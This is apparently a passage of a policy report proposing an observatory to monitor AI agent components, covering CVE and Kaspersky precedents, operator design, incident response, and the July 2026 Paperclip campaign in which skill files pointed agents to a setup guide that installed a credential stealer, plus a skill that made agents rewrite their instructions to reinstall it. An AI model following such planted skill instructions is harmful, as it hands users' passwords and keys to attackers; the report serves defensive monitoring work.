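In September CISA publicly claimed the leading role in the CVE programme, and several board members disputed the claim in anonymous interviews. CISA argued that private operators would have conflicts of interest, since software companies sometimes prefer to keep flaws quiet. The board members said volunteers around the world supply about 90% of the material. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* cites data that US taxpayers paid for about 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 records added in six months.

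The programme depended on the United States more than that share suggests, because the other 90% of records also needed the website and staff that the MITRE contract paid for. An observatory with hundreds of contributors could have the same weakness if one sponsor paid for its central operations.

CVE's funding now looks safer, but outsiders can't check the terms. The CVE Board's (2026) minutes for its January meeting record an assurance that there would be no funding cliff in March. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026) cites sources who said CISA appeared to have moved the programme to a protected line in its budget. One of those sources called the agreement "a mystery contract with a mystery number", and the board's minutes record another refusal to show a board member the contract.

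Congress has considered putting the programme into law. A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill would have created a 15-member board and, as runZero points out, made CISA the programme's operator instead of its sponsor. The House Rules Committee didn't select it for a vote. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response branch, supported recognising the programme in law but warned against detailed rules. In Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), she gives the example of a pilot that lets selected AI companies assign identifiers to flaws found with their own models. Rigid rules about who can join could make such changes harder. A law establishing an observatory should therefore secure its duties and budget but let the operator update its definition of a component.

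Secure funding doesn't guarantee good data or stable staffing. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts doubted CISA's September 2026 plan to improve CVE records because it didn't address software identifiers and CISA hadn't released baseline figures. A month later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Cerkovnik, who held that position, was leaving.

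### The Kaspersky ban

Kaspersky is an antivirus company based in Moscow. Its Kaspersky Security Network can collect details of downloaded files, running applications and user accounts from customers' machines. An observatory would need similar data to count installed components.

In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce banned Kaspersky from supplying antivirus and cybersecurity products to Americans. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security based the ban on its judgment that Russian law could force the company to hand over data or help install malicious code, not on how well the software detected malware (*Final Determination*, 2024).

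Kaspersky stored North American users' threat data in Switzerland and argued that its staff in Russia could see only totals or anonymous data. The Bureau replied that Kaspersky's leaders could change these policies at will and its engineers could bypass them. It also rejected Kaspersky's offer to change its US operations and staffing, because employees in Russia would still have had technical access.

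An observatory therefore can't rely on a neutral server location and a promise to look only at totals. Secure aggregation offers better protection because the operator never receives individual answers. But secure aggregation wouldn't have fully answered the objection to Kaspersky, because the company's software has deep access to each machine and receives regular updates from the company. An observatory could avoid that problem by taking totals from existing hosts instead of installing its own software.

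The ban also shows how quickly a data source can disappear. Kaspersky stopped US sales in July and began to close its American operations (Kaspersky, 2024). From 29 September it could no longer run its network on Americans' machines. If an observatory had relied on Kaspersky to count a server on 40,000 machines, 10,000 of them American, the count would have fallen by a quarter without anyone uninstalling the server.

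According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* page, the ban exempts purely informational threat intelligence. Kaspersky could therefore still publish findings for American readers after it lost its American telemetry. An observatory that keeps its public records separate from its telemetry would have a better chance of surviving a similar dispute.

### One operator or several

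A central operator can give each component one ID, remove duplicates and apply one definition of "malicious". It is also more likely to notice when two companies that each report one victim are describing the same attack. Users know whom to blame for a mistake. But one budget cut, court order or diplomatic dispute can affect the whole collection.

Several operators that share a format spread this risk. Suppose each has a 5% chance of closing in any year. With one operator, the chance of losing the whole service is 5%. With four, the chance that at least one closes and leaves a small gap is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, but the chance that all four close is only about one in 160,000. The calculation assumes that the closures are unrelated, so it would be badly wrong if the same government funded all four.

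Dividing the work can also cause double counting. If operators in three countries report a server on 1,000, 800 and 500 machines, the true total could be from 1,000 to 2,300, depending on how many machines appear in more than one count. The simplest solution is for each host to report each machine to only one operator, based on the user's country.

CVE already combines the two designs. More than 530 organisations can assign identifiers, but they follow common rules and rely on shared infrastructure. ENISA joined them in 2024, began overseeing other European members in November 2025, and wants to reach the same level as CISA and MITRE. Its representative described a model in which organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps elsewhere oversee nearby members. Some Europeans remain uneasy about depending on a US government contract.

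Agent components need less central numbering than software flaws do. Any operator can hash a package and get the same ID as everyone else, provided the format specifies exactly which files to include and how to treat blank spaces. For remote servers, which have no package to hash, operators would have to share the address, the date and a hash of the tool descriptions.

### Dividing the duties among four parties

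No candidate is well suited to every task, so dividing the tasks among them is probably best. A foundation would keep the public records, including snapshots, component IDs and confirmed findings. Hosts would send it aggregate counts. A government body with no power to fine the companies would handle confidential reports, and universities would audit the results.

Suppose a host maker discovers on Monday morning that a remote email server is copying users' messages. The maker reports this in confidence to the government body, which asks other host makers for evidence and finds a second case by evening. On Tuesday, two reviewers confirm the finding and the foundation publishes it. That night's counts show between 10,000 and 50,000 accounts are connected to the server. A few months later, a university team checks the dates, the count and the reviewers' decision.

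One organisation with all the data might have published the finding a day earlier, on Monday night. At the rate estimated for postmark-mcp, a day's delay would expose thousands more emails. A confidential warning to all hosts on Monday would reduce that number, but only if the government body could send it before the reviewers had finished.

| Part | Cost in speed | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|
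| Foundation keeps public records | Small for daily copies, larger when members must agree on a new format | Members that make hosts may resist embarrassing findings |
| Hosts send aggregate counts | About a day | Outsiders can't check the original logs |
| Government body handles confidential reports | Hours or days to check each report and decide what to release | Secrecy can hide its mistakes |
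| Universities audit the results | Months | Auditors can expose an error but can't make anyone correct it |

Auditors could test the hosts' counts without reading users' records. A university team might connect a harmless test server to 200 of its own accounts, then ask the host maker in confidence for the exact number of connections it counted, since the published bands would be too broad for this test. If the number were 120, the host would be missing 40% of the connections. A public research funder should choose and pay the auditors, since a host maker could otherwise pick a lenient team.

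When a number is wrong, each of the four parties can blame another. Their agreement should therefore make one party responsible for every published figure and require it to answer an audit within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The government body's confidential decisions need a different check, such as an inspector who can read the reports and publish a yearly account of delays and errors. The contracts and budgets should also be public, so that board members don't have to guess when the money will run out, as CVE's board members did.

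The agreement also has to cover a party's departure. The foundation's archive could go offline, as ClawHub's did, so at least two organisations in different countries, with different sponsors, should hold full copies of the public records and the software needed to continue them. If a host maker leaves, the others can't reconstruct its private counts, so the foundation should mark the break in the series and recalculate earlier totals without that host before comparing years.

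## Acting on findings and testing whether monitoring works

An observatory can confirm that an email server is stealing mail, but it can't remove the server from a registry or from anyone's laptop. Registries, host makers, employers and users each control part of the response, and some of it is outside anyone's control. A test of monitoring therefore has to cover both how quickly the observatory makes a finding and what these groups do with it.

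### From a finding to a response

A full response has seven steps.

| Step | Who can act | Where nobody has the power |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the harm | Observatory, registry, security companies | Outsiders can't read a remote server's code |
| Estimate its reach | Host makers, security companies, employers | Nobody can count copies on machines that send no data |
| Notify the registry and publisher | Anyone | Nobody can make an anonymous publisher reply |
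| Remove or block | Registry for the listing, host maker or employer for the agent | Nobody can block a component remotely on a host that lacks the feature |
| Warn users | Host makers, employers, registries with user accounts | Nobody has a list of people who copied a skill by hand |
| Clean up copies | Users, owners of repositories that contain copies | Nobody can find every copy |
| Report to an authority | Host makers and publishers, sometimes as a legal duty | Authorities often can't order a foreign registry to act |

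The observatory should save the files and alert the registry before it contacts the publisher, who may be the attacker. According to ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the registry can hide a suspicious listing while it investigates and restore it after a false alarm. Hiding the listing stops new installations and does little lasting damage to an innocent publisher.

Vulnerable components are harder to deal with than malicious ones. ClawHub tells people to report flaws in a skill's code to its publisher, and the MCP Registry doesn't remove servers for having security flaws. If the publisher has abandoned the component, neither catalogue will repair it. Even when the MCP Registry deletes a malicious server, the record stays readable under the status "deleted", and other catalogues decide whether to drop their copies.

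Deleting a listing doesn't affect installed copies, but some software makers can remove those too. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) explains that when the company removes a malicious extension for its code editor, VS Code, the editor also uninstalls existing copies. Before the company takes this step, security engineers check the extensions that automated tests have flagged. In roughly the first half of 2025, Microsoft reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110, so automatically uninstalling every suspect would probably have removed some harmless ones.

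In Claude Code, a company's administrators can block a plugin marketplace. The software then does not install or update plugins from it, according to Anthropic. Home users have no administrator to do this for them.

Users also need to know what to do after the component is gone. Uninstalling a skill doesn't make a stolen password safe again, so a warning should list the harmful versions and the credentials to replace. Some skills are also hard to remove. Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for agents, found one written to make the agent edit its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it.

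Copies of malicious skills can remain available after researchers expose them. Some of the 30 or more skills in a campaign exposed in February were still available when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote their report. Authorities can help spread warnings, as Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, did in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, but the copies still have to be removed.

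### The Paperclip campaign of July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a campaign against users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. On 2 July, the GitHub user karli-paperclip registered a web domain resembling Paperclip's name and copied the whole Paperclip project into a lookalike account. By 5 July the copied skills, still harmless, were collecting installs on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel.

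On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and told the agent to open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent that followed the guide would download a program that searched the machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. The same day, one of the skills was eighth on the registry's trending list, and the registry showed a combined 46,600 installs for six of them.

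On PyPI, the Python code registry, researchers caught one of the attacker's malicious packages within two hours on 13 July and another within an hour on 20 July. The skills, by contrast, stayed up and kept trending until Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August while preparing a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity and 22 days after the skills became malicious. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that users still had to delete their installed copies by hand.

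An observatory could have ended the campaign much sooner by comparing registries. OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, published a record of the PyPI package on the evening of 13 July. The record, *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), includes the attacker's domain, which had been in the setup guide since 11 July. Searching saved skill files for that domain on 14 July would have found the guide, but only if the observatory had saved every file in each skill folder, since the main files looked harmless. If the registries had then acted as fast as they did in August, the skills would have been dangerous for three or four days instead of 22.

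A name check could have helped even earlier. The lookalike account appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, six days before the skills turned malicious, and Paperclip's developers could have reported the impersonation. But a registry might reasonably have left the listing up, because people often copy open-source projects for good reasons.

The number of people who lost credentials is unknown and could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands. The whole family of skills had 1.7 million installs by August, and individual skills had nearly 300,000 each. If most people installed six skills together, the total represents about 300,000 installations of one bundle. Some of those came before 11 July, others may have been repeat or automated installs, and the setup guide did nothing unless an agent opened it.

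Better evidence would have to come from the victims' side. Security companies could search for the hashes that Zenity Labs published, and employers could check their network logs for connections to the attacker's domain. According to the OSV record for the PyPI package, the attacker quickly tested stolen credentials.

### From a trend to a policy

Trends call for a slower response, and people can easily use a rising trend to justify almost any policy. An authority can guard against this by choosing its indicator, threshold and action before it sees the data.

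Suppose a health regulator wants to know when agents start to renew prescriptions in large numbers. In January 2027 it publishes a plan:

- **Indicator:** accounts connected to components that can send a renewal request, counting only hosts that report in every quarter.
- **Threshold:** more than 50,000 accounts for two quarters in a row.
- **Action:** a questionnaire to 200 pharmacies.
- **Review date:** 1 July 2029.

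The count reaches 55,000 in the first quarter of 2028 and 70,000 in the second, so the regulator sends the questionnaire. The pharmacies reply that agents send 4% of renewals. They also report that 3% of the agents' requests are accidental duplicates, compared with 1% of patients' own. The regulator then requires pharmacies to check agents' requests for duplicates before dispensing. In July 2029, the regulator keeps the rule if the duplicate rate has fallen below 1.5% and revises it otherwise. It also decides whether the indicator is still worth collecting.

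The regulator used the component count only to decide when to send the questionnaire. The count didn't justify the rule, because it doesn't measure duplicates. To test whether the count helped with timing, officials should write down their plans before they see each new count. If they would have sent the questionnaire in 2028 anyway, the observatory didn't affect that decision.

Unit 42 reports that outside research published in February 2026 prompted the ClawHub registry to change its policy by adding VirusTotal and another scanner. Unit 42 later found five malicious skills still available, including one with an oversized file that got past both scanners. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts.

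It is much harder to say whether the new policy reduced harm. By 16 February, before the policy could have had much effect, Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub had more than doubled since its first audit. But the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to less than 8%, because the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. An observatory that promised to reduce "malicious skills" could use the same data to claim success or failure unless it had specified whether it meant the count or the share.

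### Performance measures and agreed trials

Coverage is the share of components in use that the observatory has on record. To measure it, the observatory needs data from outside its own lists. It could ask volunteers to supply the components installed on their machines, draw a random sample of those components and check how many are in its census.

Delay should be split into stages, because each has a different remedy. PyPI (2026) did this after attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. The first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the files 1 hour 12 minutes later. People and automated systems still downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. In the Paperclip case, removal took about 2% of the 22 days, so earlier detection would have reduced the delay far more than a faster takedown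 process.

PyPI also provides a benchmark for removal. In 2025 it received more than 2,000 malware reports and handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). An observatory should check that downloads stop after removal. Downloads of both of the Paperclip attacker's packages continued until 26 July, well after researchers had identified the packages, although some of those downloads could have come from mirrors.

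The observatory should count an accusation as false if an appeal succeeds or an independent reviewer rejects the finding. It should count a decision as changed only if the decision-maker recorded a different plan beforehand.

Detection delay can be measured only for attacks that someone eventually discovers. Trials can also show how many malicious components the observatory misses, because the auditors know how many they planted. A university team could publish 50 harmless components across several registries, using a marker in each component that means "treat this as malicious". Some would be new listings, some would gain the marker in an update, and some would be copies of a component that the observatory had already flagged elsewhere. The team would record which ones the observatory found and how long it took to alert the registry.

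Everyone affected has to agree before the team places test components in registries. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security firm's harmless test skill reached about 26,000 agents, by the firm's own count, and collected users' email addresses. In an agreed trial, only the auditors' own machines would install the components, one person at each registry would know about them, and the team would delete them all on a fixed date. The observatory's reviewers wouldn't know which components were part of the test.

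A good result would show that the observatory's crawling, matching and reporting work. It would be weaker evidence of how well the observatory detects new kinds of attack, because auditors can only plant what they have thought of.

### A worked scorecard

Suppose an observatory publishes findings about 20 harmful components in its first year. These are its results:

| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
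| Volunteers' components found in the census | 150 of 200 (75%) | 80% |
| Trial components found within a week | 42 of 50 (84%) | 80% |
| Median delay before detection | 6 days | 3 days |
| Removals within a day of notifying the registry | 15 of 20 (75%) | 90% |
| Findings made before anyone else's | 6 of 20 (30%) | 25% |
| Published accusations withdrawn | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2% at most |
| Recorded decisions that changed | 3 of 12 (25%) | 2 decisions |

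The observatory missed four of its seven targets, and its response should depend on why. If four of the five late removals were at one registry that removed nothing on time, the other registries met the deadline in 15 of 16 cases (94%). In that case, the observatory should seek an agreement with the slow registry instead of rebuilding its reporting system.

The scorecard's rates are also imprecise because they come from few cases. The 95% interval for the trial result runs from about 71% to 92%, so the true detection rate could be below the target. One accusation out of 20 was withdrawn, which gives an interval of roughly 0.1% to 25%. The observatory would need several years of findings to show that it rarely accuses innocent publishers, but it should investigate that one mistake immediately.

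The seven results shouldn't be combined into a single score. An average would let wide coverage offset false accusations, even though that coverage doesn't help the people who were wrongly accused.

### Gaming, displacement and graver risks

Critics can object that people will game any number that has consequences (Goodhart's law). A publisher just above the 50,000-account threshold could split one prescription component into two. Registries could shorten their removal times by deleting everything people report. Attackers already benefit from popularity counts. Zenity found a malicious skill that passed 250,000 installs, entered a registry's top 150 and went undetected for several months.

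The observatory can make its indicators harder to game by counting a publisher's components together and by pairing measures where improving one can worsen the other, such as removal time and successful appeals. It can also inspect components at random, so that publishers can't avoid review by staying under a threshold. These steps won't remove the incentive to game the indicators. An indicator that only prompts a questionnaire is safer than one that triggers a fine, because publishers gain less by manipulating it.

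Publishers may also move to channels that nobody watches. The Paperclip attacker's skills lasted for weeks, while the PyPI packages were caught within hours. This shows how much longer an attack can last where monitoring is weak, though it isn't a clear case of an attacker moving to avoid monitoring, since the attacker had made the skills malicious two days before trying PyPI. Stricter checks on skills could push attackers towards private downloads or custom remote servers.

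Pushing attackers to a different channel can still be worthwhile if that channel reaches fewer people. For example, a malicious skill on an obscure website won't appear on a trending list. The observatory could track the shift by sampling the components on its volunteers' machines. If the share from outside every monitored registry rose from 10% to 25% after a new rule, the observatory would know where to look next. If confirmed attacks also still reached as many people as before, the rule would have moved the harm without reducing it.

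A harder objection to answer is that focusing on what is easy to count will draw attention away from more serious risks. A November report by the security company Acronis illustrates this. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the report, gives the number of skills in its headline. It also describes one operator who connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools, in a campaign that involved emergency services and government systems in Taiwan. That operator would not add to a count of malicious skills, however much damage the campaign did.

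One remedy is to reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for investigating serious incidents whether or not they involve a public component. Each year the observatory could also take a list of serious agent incidents from an outside source and publish the share that its data could have detected. One possible source is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that already has an entry on malicious OpenClaw skills drawing on Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026). If the observatory could have detected only two of ten incidents, regulators would know not to assume that a year with few findings was safe. But publishing the share would only expose the problem, and a rising count of bad skills will probably still attract funding more easily than an open-ended investigation.

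### When to close or redesign the observatory

The funder should set the conditions for closing the observatory before the work begins, while nobody's job depends on them. A reasonable rule would be to close it after three years if it has changed no recorded decision and outsiders have found every confirmed harmful component before it did.

If the observatory informed 30 decisions and changed none, that could be by chance, and the true share of decisions it changes could still be as high as about 10%. At ten decisions a year, that is at most about one changed decision annually. If the observatory costs £2 million a year, the funder has to judge whether one better decision is worth that much. It might be if the decision kept a malicious payment server off thousands of machines, but probably not if it only brought a questionnaire forward by a month.

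Other results would justify a redesign:

- If the census contains less than half of the components on volunteers' machines, the observatory should spend less on crawling registries and more on obtaining counts from hosts.
- If it finds attacks quickly but registries take weeks to act, it should stop expanding its detection work until it has agreements with them.
- If independent reviewers reject more than 5% of its accusations over several years, it should stop naming components publicly and send its findings only to registries and hosts until it has fixed its review process.
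- If regulators use only the yearly trends, it could replace daily collection with a quarterly snapshot and leave urgent warnings to security companies.

Even if the observatory closes, the organisations that hold copies of its public snapshots should keep them, since storage would cost little.
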